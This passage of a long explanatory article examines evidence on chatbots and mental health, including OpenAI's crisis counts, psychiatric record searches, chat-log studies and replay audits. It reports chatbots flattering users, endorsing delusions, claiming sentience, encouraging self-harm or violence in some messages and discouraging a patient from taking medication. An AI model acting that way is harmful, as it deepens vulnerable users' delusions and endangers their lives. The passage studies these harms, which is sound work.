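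| 25 or older, high-rate country | 18 | 100 million | 400 million |
| Expected deaths a week | | about 1,350 | about 2,150 |

The two mixes differ by about 800 deaths a week, 50 times the effect of a 1 percent rise in risk. If ChatGPT became popular among older people in high-rate countries, deaths among its users would rise steeply even if it harmed nobody. A critic who compared those deaths with the world average would blame ChatGPT for a change in its audience. Likewise, a company with mostly young users could claim credit for their low death rate.

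### Who confides in a chatbot

The weekly share of users who express suicidal intent could rise because more users are in despair, because more of them tell ChatGPT about it, or because OpenAI's detector has become more sensitive. Only the first would mean that users were doing worse, and even then ChatGPT might not be the cause.

Far more people express suicidal intent than die by suicide. Even if all 1,400 expected deaths a week were among the 1.2 million people OpenAI flagged, only about 1 in 860 of those people would die that week. Many of those who die may never have told ChatGPT they were suicidal.

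People in distress have reasons to seek out a chatbot. Miers and Yeh point out that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and some fear stigma or an intervention they did not agree to. A chatbot is free, always available and unlikely to call the police. The people who confide in one may therefore include many who were already at high risk and would otherwise have told nobody.

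Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR, Rottenberg had described her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months while hiding them from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. But without a chatbot, Rottenberg might have told no one. OpenAI's method would count her conversations the same way in either case.

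### Reports of prevented suicides

Altman also told Carlson that he hears all day about lives that ChatGPT has saved. The most cited evidence for such claims concerns an older product, the companion app Replika. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used it. Thirty of them, or 3 percent, wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said that it had almost certainly been "solely responsible" for this at least once.

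The researchers had not asked about suicide, so these thirty people raised the subject themselves. That makes it less likely that the survey put the idea in their heads, and it suggests that others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. Some of the thirty may well be alive because of Replika. But the study has the same weaknesses as the reports of harm:

- It included only people who had used Replika for more than a month, which left out anyone who had quit sooner because it upset them.
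- Nobody who had died could answer.
- There was no comparison with similar students who did not use Replika.
- The thirty people were judging their own counterfactuals, which they could not observe any more than a bereaved family can.

The researchers wrote that the positive findings need further study because of selection bias. They found that 90 percent of the students were lonely, compared with 53 percent in earlier research on US students. They could not tell whether loneliness had drawn the students to the app.

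At the average world suicide rate, we would expect about 0.09 deaths a year among 1,006 people. Even if these students had ten times the average risk, we would expect only about one. So most of the thirty would probably have survived without Replika, although some might have attempted suicide, which is a serious harm in itself. If we applied the 3 percent to all of Replika's nearly 25 million users, we would conclude that it had prevented about 750,000 suicide attempts. Those can't all be lives saved, since we would expect only about 2,250 of 25 million people to die by suicide in a year. Counting them that way would be the same mistake as treating 1.2 million crisis conversations as 1.2 million people harmed.

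The Replika of 2021 also differed from today's general chatbots. It combined a language model with scripts that clinical psychologists wrote, and when people used words associated with suicide, it immediately referred them to crisis services. Any benefit may have come from those features.

In a British poll of 2,000 people by Censuswide for the charity Mental Health UK, 37 percent said they had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, The Independent reported. Of these users, 20 percent said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis, according to Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. But 9 percent said a chatbot had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11 percent said one had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, according to Healthcare Management's article of the same title.

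The poll's two questions describe events of different severity, the same person could answer yes to both, and every answer depends on the person's own view of the cause. Subtracting 9 from 20 therefore doesn't show that chatbots prevent more crises than they cause. But anyone who accepts the 20 percent as evidence that chatbots prevent crises should also accept the 9 percent as evidence that they cause them. The poll makes it plausible that chatbots help some people and hurt others.

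### What a company could publish

The simplest improvement would be for companies to publish the number of users by age band and country, so that researchers could replace the invented table above with a real one. Companies could also publish their classifiers' error rates. Clinicians could estimate false alarms by reviewing a random sample of flagged conversations. Estimating missed cases takes more work because they are so rare. If the classifier misses 5 cases in every 10,000 unflagged users, clinicians would need to review far more than 10,000 of those users to get a precise estimate. Companies should report these rates by language and age, since a classifier that works well for English-speaking adults may miss teenagers or speakers of other languages.

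OpenAI already has a process that could produce data on outcomes. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the contact, ideally within an hour. OpenAI could report how many cases the staff review, how many they confirm, how long alerts take and whether the contact reached the user. With users' consent, researchers could ask them a month later whether they had found help or harmed themselves.

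These numbers would also be useful for the similar alerts that go to parents. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* notes that the public does not know how long these alerts take or how often the system fails to send one. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts had failed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with disturbing conversations.

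Monitoring should cover the loss of a chatbot as well as its use. *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, by the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, calls for evidence on dependency and on how suddenly losing a service affects users' mental health. If some people rely on a chatbot to get through a crisis, a company could cause harm by withdrawing it.

The most informative step would be to link accounts to death records. Researchers could then count deaths among flagged users instead of assuming that users die at the average rate. A higher death rate among flagged users than among others would mainly show that the detector picks out people in distress. It would be more useful to compare similar flagged users who received different versions of the model. Detecting a small change would require records of many deaths. If the linked records covered 3,600 deaths a year among flagged users, a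 comparison of two years could just about distinguish a 5 percent fall from chance, but not a 1 percent fall.

Privacy is the main obstacle. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Altman has declined to give researchers the conversations of dead users who had not consented to sharing them. Reiley, who wants researchers to have access, called the privacy argument "a little rich" from an industry that depends on personal information. Anthropic has let three outside research groups study hundreds of thousands of Claude conversations, but only through summaries and totals. Its privacy standard requires that nobody be able to match the released data to other information about the same person, so those releases can't be linked to death records. A study of deaths would have to match the records inside a secure facility and release only totals.

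## Psychiatric records in Denmark and the United States

Unlike OpenAI's weekly counts, psychiatric records include a diagnosis by a clinician who met the person. Two research teams, one in Denmark and one in the United States, have searched these records for mentions of chatbots. But clinicians often don't know whether a patient uses a chatbot, and they rarely see what the patient typed.

### The Danish search

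The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had earlier warned that agreeable chatbots could worsen psychosis in people prone to it, led the group behind the Danish study, published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in February 2026. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the group searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients. The psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million residents, treated these patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people most often mistype its name.

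The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them, 6 cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 5 patients had used a chatbot to count calories in ways that worsened an eating disorder. The other cases included mania and compulsive chatbot use by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

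The notes also described uses that seemed helpful. Thirty-two patients had used a chatbot for company, for informal talk therapy or to understand their symptoms, and 20 had used one to organize practical tasks. The researchers did not measure whether these patients got better, and they could not tell whether the 38 would have got worse without a chatbot.

The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the 54,000, but this is not the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. A case was counted only if the patient brought up the subject and someone wrote it down. Most chatbot use probably went unrecorded. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents had used a chatbot for their mental health, though some of these surveys included only people who already used chatbots. If only a tenth of the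 Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be 5,400 people, 43 times the number whose notes mention one.

Notes that mentioned possibly harmful chatbot use became more common over the study period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness of chatbots among staff. He also believes that the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". The study probably did miss many harmed patients, but it also missed many who used a chatbot without harm or with some benefit. A clinician has more reason to write down that a chatbot agreed with a delusion than that it suggested a recipe. So we can't conclude from 38 cases among 126 patients that chatbots harm 30 percent of the patients who use them.

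### The Vanderbilt search

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. The search followed reports from clinicians there that more patients were arriving with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A hospital studied because its clinicians noticed an increase may have more cases than a typical hospital.

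The researchers began with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. They picked out notes containing AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read the notes to remove accidental matches. This left 73 patients, whom two raters sorted into three groups:

- 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning that chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis;
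- 28 had delusions that involved AI, but no documented chatbot use;
- 17 had used AI in a neutral way, for example to look for recipes.

The raters agreed on 86 percent of their classifications, and a third researcher settled the rest. The two raters could still have agreed on a wrong classification, because both read the same notes and neither could know how ill the patient would have been without the chatbot.

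There were as many patients who had delusions about AI but no known chatbot use as patients with "AI psychosis". A delusion about ChatGPT is therefore not by itself evidence that ChatGPT caused the illness. Without AI, the person might have had a similar delusion about television.

The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. They called it an "amplifier" in 18 cases, meaning that it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In 6 it was the "object" of the delusions, and in 3 it was a "catalyst" that set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category. Most of the 28 had a psychiatric history, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The study therefore offers little evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, and somewhat more that they worsen it in people who are already ill.

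Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 8 of the 28 patients with other AI-related delusions and 3 of the 17 neutral users. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. In this account, psychosis begins first and leads to chatbot use, which then makes the psychosis worse.

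The way clinicians write notes could also explain some of the difference. Eleven of the 17 neutral users had schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder. Patients with long-term illnesses tend to have many notes, any of which could include a passing remark about using a chatbot for recipes. Someone arriving in a first crisis may have only a few notes, written while staff are trying to find out what went wrong. Researchers would need to know how many other first-episode patients used chatbots without apparent harm to show that this group is especially vulnerable.

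The timing of the cases is also hard to interpret. Twenty-four of the 28 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study's 40 months, about 16 would have come after the release. But chatbot use was growing, and if four times as many patients used chatbots in an average month after the release as before it, we would expect about 24 even if the risk per user never changed. The later period also includes months in which ChatGPT ran on newer models, and the notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

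### Whether the figures agree with OpenAI's

Bergson and colleagues calculate a prevalence of 0.013 percent and write that it "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, but the figures measure different things, as the table shows.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.013% (Bergson and colleagues) | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | All mental health patients at Vanderbilt over 40 months |
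| 0.07% (OpenAI) | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | Users active in one week |
| 0.01% (OpenAI) | Messages with such signs | All messages |
| 0.07% (Danish records) | Patients whom a chatbot possibly harmed in any way | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients over almost three years |

OpenAI's 0.01 percent is the closest match to 0.013 percent, but it is a share of messages, not people. OpenAI's share of users, 0.07 percent, is about five times the Vanderbilt figure and covers a week instead of 40 months. We can't convert the weekly share to a 40-month share without knowing how often the same people show signs of psychosis. It would still be 0.07 percent if the same users did so every week, but about 12 percent if they were different users each week.

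The 28 cases are 0.013 percent of all 215,712 mental health patients, most of whom presumably never had psychosis. The paper also describes this figure as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but the diagnosis was required only for being counted as a case. If, for example, 5 percent of the patients had a psychotic disorder, the prevalence among them would be 0.26 percent, twenty times as high.

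The Danish figure of 0.07 percent matches OpenAI's share of users only by coincidence, since the Danish figure includes eating disorders and self-harm. Even if both figures covered only psychosis, a match would not be evidence for either figure. Psychosis is far more common among psychiatric patients than among ChatGPT users in general, so equal rates would need an explanation. OpenAI's figure also includes users whose psychosis had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

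### Judging the cause in one patient

Doctors have long had to decide whether a drug caused a particular patient's symptoms. They ask whether the symptoms began after the drug, improved when the patient stopped taking it and returned when the patient restarted it, and whether anything else could explain them. The Naranjo scale assigns points to the answers. A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful". The World Health Organization's system uses similar categories without points. As *Use of case reports and the Adverse Event Reporting System* explains, the assessor picks the category whose criteria the case meets best.

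Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient to whom we can apply the scale. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She also had depression and anxiety, but had never been psychotic. She started using GPT-4o after losing a lot of sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years before, and one thing she wanted to know was whether there was an AI version of him that she was "supposed to find". She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information. It warned that it could not replace her brother, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with her brother.

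Her doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs, and the delusions resolved within a week. After she left, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she resumed using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic.

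The table shows the case's scores on the Naranjo scale, with the chatbot as the drug. In the generous reading, each apparent match counts. In the cautious reading, the answer is "don't know", which scores 0, wherever something else changed at the same time or the order of events is unclear.

| Question | Yes / no | Generous | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports conclusively establish the reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
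| Did it begin after the exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 / −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level in the body? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Did its severity change with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
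| Did earlier exposures cause a similar reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm that it happened? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 5 (probable) | 0 (doubtful) |

The order of events is unclear because Ms. A may already have been developing the delusion when she first opened the chatbot. Her idea that she was "supposed to find" her brother could have been an early symptom. Her recovery also coincided with starting an antipsychotic and stopping the stimulant, and her relapse with stopping the antipsychotic, restarting the stimulant and losing more sleep. On the generous reading, the stimulant would score at least as highly as the chatbot. The scale cannot separate the effects of exposures that stop and restart together, and more than one of them may have been necessary for the psychosis.

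This problem also affects ordinary drugs. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* (Hariri, 2026) reports a suspected drug reaction that scored 4 points, or "possible". Ruling out the patient's other medicines as causes would have changed the answer to one question and raised the score to 7, or "probable". A low "possible" score is also easy to reach. Every patient in *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, a set of eye inflammation cases, scored 2. They gained points because doctors could confirm the inflammation and it followed vaccination, and lost one because it had other possible causes.

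The chat logs add evidence that the scale does not count. After reading them, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had played a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming the first delusions. By the second episode, ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which Ms. A found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without the chatbot's encouragement. The researchers thought this supported the possibility that its role was "more coincidental than causal". But the belief about her brother was not new, and the earlier conversations may have helped establish it.

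Lost sleep can be an alternative explanation for harm or part of the chatbot's effect. Ms. A's shift on call kept her awake before she had used the chatbot, but she spent the next sleepless night talking to it. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who became manic and psychotic after three months and thousands of messages with a chatbot. She recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to it. If she would otherwise have slept, some of the harm from lost sleep is attributable to the chatbot. But she also had a family history of mood disorders, probably had a viral infection, and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She later became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, so she might have become ill without a chatbot, perhaps at a later age.

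A chatbot's effect on treatment can be easier to establish than its effect on the onset of illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs, which his doctors considered the more likely cause. In the emergency department he declined an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice, and the transcript shows that ChatGPT had discouraged him from taking it. His stated reason and the matching message are evidence that the chatbot influenced his decision, though he might have refused anyway. The patient also gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. This was an informal test of another comparator, a chatbot that answers differently, but it can't show whether he would have followed that advice while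 manic.

### A study that would improve on these

The first improvement would be to ask every patient about chatbots, including those who seem unharmed. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking what people use a chatbot for, how far they trust it, and whether they use it most when sleepless, intoxicated or under stress. Clinicians should also ask whether the use began before the first symptoms, and whether it has helped. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they tell it. Researchers would therefore need permission to read some of the conversations.

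*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) argues that recognizing AI-associated psychosis as a separate condition may help health services and regulators track cases. But a doctor would have to decide that a chatbot had contributed to the psychosis before making the diagnosis, so the diagnosis would assume what researchers want to test. Records of the diagnosis would also omit chatbot users who stayed well. A standard entry for chatbot use in every patient's record would avoid both problems.

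The second improvement would be to add a comparison group. Researchers could enroll young psychiatric patients who have never been psychotic, record their chatbot use, and compare heavy users with light users of similar age, diagnosis, sleep and drug use. Linking these records to national registers of hospital admissions, prescriptions and deaths would show who later became ill, whether or not a clinician suspected a chatbot. It would also show whether chatbot users had fewer crises than similar patients.

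Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 1 percent of light users develop psychosis within a year and that heavy use raises this to 1.25 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 28,000 people in each group. Together, the two groups would be slightly larger than the Danish study. Even then, unnoticed early symptoms could explain both the heavy use and the later diagnosis. Repeating the questions every few months would help researchers see whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

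### Whether psychosis has become more common

If chatbots caused many new cases of psychosis, the number of people diagnosed each year should rise. A study of over 12 million people in Ontario, Canada, published in February 2026, found that new diagnoses of psychotic disorders at ages 14 to 20 rose by 60 percent, from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000 people a year, according to University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis*. The increase took place between 1997 and 2023, and rates at ages 21 to 50 were stable or fell, according to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026).

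Chatbots cannot explain most of this rise, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and the data end in 2023. The researchers do not know the cause, but they suggest that drug use early in life and having older parents may have contributed, and that some of the increase may reflect better care and earlier diagnosis.

The earlier trend will make any effect of chatbots harder to detect. A 60 percent rise over 26 years averages about 1.8 percent a year. If the rise continued at that pace, the rate among 14- to 20-year-olds would be over 5 percent higher in 2026 than in 2023 even if chatbots had no effect. A researcher who simply compared those two years could attribute the whole increase to chatbots.

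A flat rate of new diagnoses would not rule out harm either, because new diagnoses exclude existing patients who get worse. In the Vanderbilt study, 11 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis had been psychotic before. Chatbots could send many such patients back to hospital without changing the number of new diagnoses.

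## Chat logs of people who became delusional

Clinical notes rarely include what a patient and a chatbot wrote to each other. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o.

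### How the researchers chose and coded the logs

Some participants answered an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, a few of them after journalists had covered their cases. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support group that also supplied the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample can be used to describe delusional conversations but not to estimate how often conversations become delusional.

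After reading samples of the logs, the team defined 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "chatbot claims to be sentient". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each code. To check the model, the researchers coded 560 messages by hand. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time (kappa 0.57), about as well as the raters agreed with one another. For one code, whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, the kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance.

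Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, so more than a third of the violence flags were false alarms.

### What the chatbots wrote

The paper says in one passage that more than 80 percent of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in another that more than 70 percent did. Both figures depend on a broad definition that includes summarizing what the user has just said, which the chatbots did in 36 percent of their messages and which counselors do on purpose. More worryingly, 37.5 percent of chatbot messages attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. In 21 percent of their messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient.

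When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings 66 percent of the time and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56 percent of the time. In about 10 percent of cases, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 17 percent of cases. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's summary and chart, but in 17 percent according to another passage. These are percentages of messages, and one user may have sent many of them. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

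Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50 percent longer. Such messages may keep people talking, but the correlation could also arise without any such effect, because a user who is already attached to a chatbot is likely both to write romantic messages and to stay longer.

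### Who influenced whom

A chat log can show who introduced an idea. One participant started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Logs also show how much each person used the chatbot. Only 42 of the 185 accounts from the support group mention intensive use, whereas the 19 logs average about 20,600 messages per person. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but some extremely long ones raised the average to 82.

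The usual explanation for these spirals is sycophancy. The user suggests something implausible, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain and goes further. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested a version of this idea on the logs of 19 people from the same project. A language model labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades:

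influence after n turns = β × e^(−λn)

Here β is the initial strength of a message's influence and λ is how fast that influence fades. The summed influence of all earlier messages raises the log-odds that the next message is delusional. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The table converts the average influence into a multiplier of the odds.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average multiplier of the odds |
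|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 |

Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If this is right, sycophancy is only part of the mechanism, because a chatbot that has once endorsed a delusion tends to stay consistent with it. Making a model less agreeable might not be enough unless it can also correct itself. Contradicting the delusion may not help the user, since Mehta and colleagues note that this is often ineffective.

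The model predicted users' messages significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on them. This is evidence of Granger causality, which means that one series helps to predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. It is weaker than ordinary causation. Someone who is becoming manic may write increasingly delusional messages over several nights, whatever the chatbot replies.

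Labeling errors could also make chatbots appear to influence users when they don't. The language model missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages. If it misses one but catches the chatbot's echo of it, the echo will help predict the user's next delusional message even if the user ignored the echo. Experiments that randomly assign people to more or less sycophantic chatbots avoid these problems, though researchers cannot ethically try to induce delusions.

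### What the logs leave out

Like the journalists who relied on chat logs, Moore and colleagues knew little about users' lives outside the chat. They had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes for their participants, and only four of the 19 gave any demographic information.

Even a complete log is a poor guide to someone's mental state. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) points out that two people can write similar things while one is agitated and rigid and the other is calm and open to doubt. It also notes that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

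*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a project at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. A chat log may begin after the illness does, so the treatment records could help to distinguish an effect of the chatbot from reverse causation, in which the illness leads to the chatbot use. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist on the project, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom.

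The 19 logs also have no comparison group of users who had similar conversations and came to no harm. If 70 percent of the replies to those users were also sycophantic, we could learn little from the high rate among the 19 about why they became delusional. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes can occur in conversations without delusions.

A log contains replies only from the chatbot the person used. To find out what another chatbot would have written, researchers have to replay the conversation with it.

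### Replaying a conversation

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed parts of the logs of 18 users. They used 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long, and followed these steps:

1. Give a new model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages.
2. Record the new model's reply, and have another language model score it for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion.
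3. Discard the reply, restore the original one, and repeat the test at the user's next message.

In the original logs, 86 percent of the scored replies contained delusional content by the study's measure. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of those replies, the figure was only 50 percent. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, scored 16 percent, which is 70 points below the original logs but only 34 points below the GPT-4o rerun.

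Much of that drop probably occurred because the researchers chose stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and a second attempt at the same reply will often be better by luck. The original ChatGPT may also have had instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the replay lacked. Comparing two replayed models is fairer and gives an improvement of 34 or 35 points. A company that compared its new model with its old model's worst replies would exaggerate its progress.

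Replay can also show the effect of a conversation's length. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate of failures to discourage self-harm from 30 to 41 percent. A test that uses only the user's last few messages would therefore underestimate the danger in long conversations.

Researchers can also hold the chatbot fixed and change what the user wrote. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes replays that rewrite one user message and keep the history and the assistant the same. Because each replay produces a pair of replies, the analysis uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs that differ. Suppose a rewrite removes a bad behavior in 40 pairs and introduces it in 10. The test calculates how often a fair coin would split 50 tosses at least that unevenly, which is less than once in 10,000 tries.

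These methods provide the comparison that the log lacks, but only for the next reply. The user's next message in the log was a response to the original reply, so nobody knows what the user would have written after a different one. To continue the conversation, researchers need someone to play the user.

### An audit with simulated users

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. Each kind of user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 10.

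The researchers then looked for the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more and created two branches from that point, one with the concerning reply and one with a safer replacement. The simulated user and the chatbot continued both branches. The methods section lists 518 eligible conversations, but the results cover 482.

In the branch with the safer reply, the chatbot's replies over the next five turns were less concerning by an average of 0.41 points on the ten-point scale. This difference is small, but it did not clearly fade in that time. The result fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that chatbots tend to continue as they began, and it is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the earlier reply themselves. They also generated new continuations for both branches, which avoids the selection problem in comparisons with original logs.

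Judging from the reported test statistics, rewriting the simulated user's message changed the chatbot's next reply by about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 for the safer chatbot reply. The two effects are not strictly comparable, because the chatbot answered the rewritten message immediately, while another user message came between the safer reply and the chatbot's next one. Still, the result shows that a chatbot's behavior depends heavily on what the user writes.

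Twenty-seven doctors rated samples of the conversations. They found 80 percent of the simulated users' messages at least broadly plausible, and their safety ratings agreed with the automated ratings about as well as they agreed with each other. The simulation is therefore a reasonable test of how chatbots respond to people who write like the simulated users.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used a simulated user, and they say their method is not meant to predict the risk to individuals. A simulated user cannot lose sleep, call a friend or die, so the study does not measure what happens to real people. The simulated user also had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so it may have persisted where a real person would have changed the subject.

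*AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect on people because it scores the delusional language in simulated users' own messages. But those users are also language models, imitating the style of people on Reddit. The researchers who replayed single messages avoided simulating whole participants because simulated conversations differed from human ones.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

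A company can analyze far more logs than researchers can collect from volunteers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for "disempowerment" in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Disempowerment includes a user coming to hold false beliefs or acting against their own values. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and another rated the rest. The researchers saw only summaries that protected users' privacy.

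| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs includes cases in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Claude most often did this by agreeing with the user, and rarely by inventing something outright. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

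The last two rows of the table come closest to measuring harm, but they rely on what users wrote in the same conversation, because the researchers could not observe what users did after closing the chat. For example, some users said that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy and that they had ended a relationship because of it. Others said they had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

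Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because many users who act on bad advice never come back to say so. But the figures could also be too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 ordinary conversation in 5,000, it would produce 300 false cases, over 40 percent of the 720. Also, a user who says they ended a relationship because of a conspiracy might have done so without Claude.

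The study counted conversations, not people, and examined each conversation separately, so it would miss a delusion that grew over weeks of chats if no single chat was severe. It also can't be used to determine how many users were already delusional when they opened the chat.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a higher share of positive ratings than average, so ratings would not have revealed the problem. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a lower share, perhaps because these users noticed and regretted what had happened. The potential for disempowerment in this sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people were leaving ratings.

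### Comparing harmed users with unharmed ones

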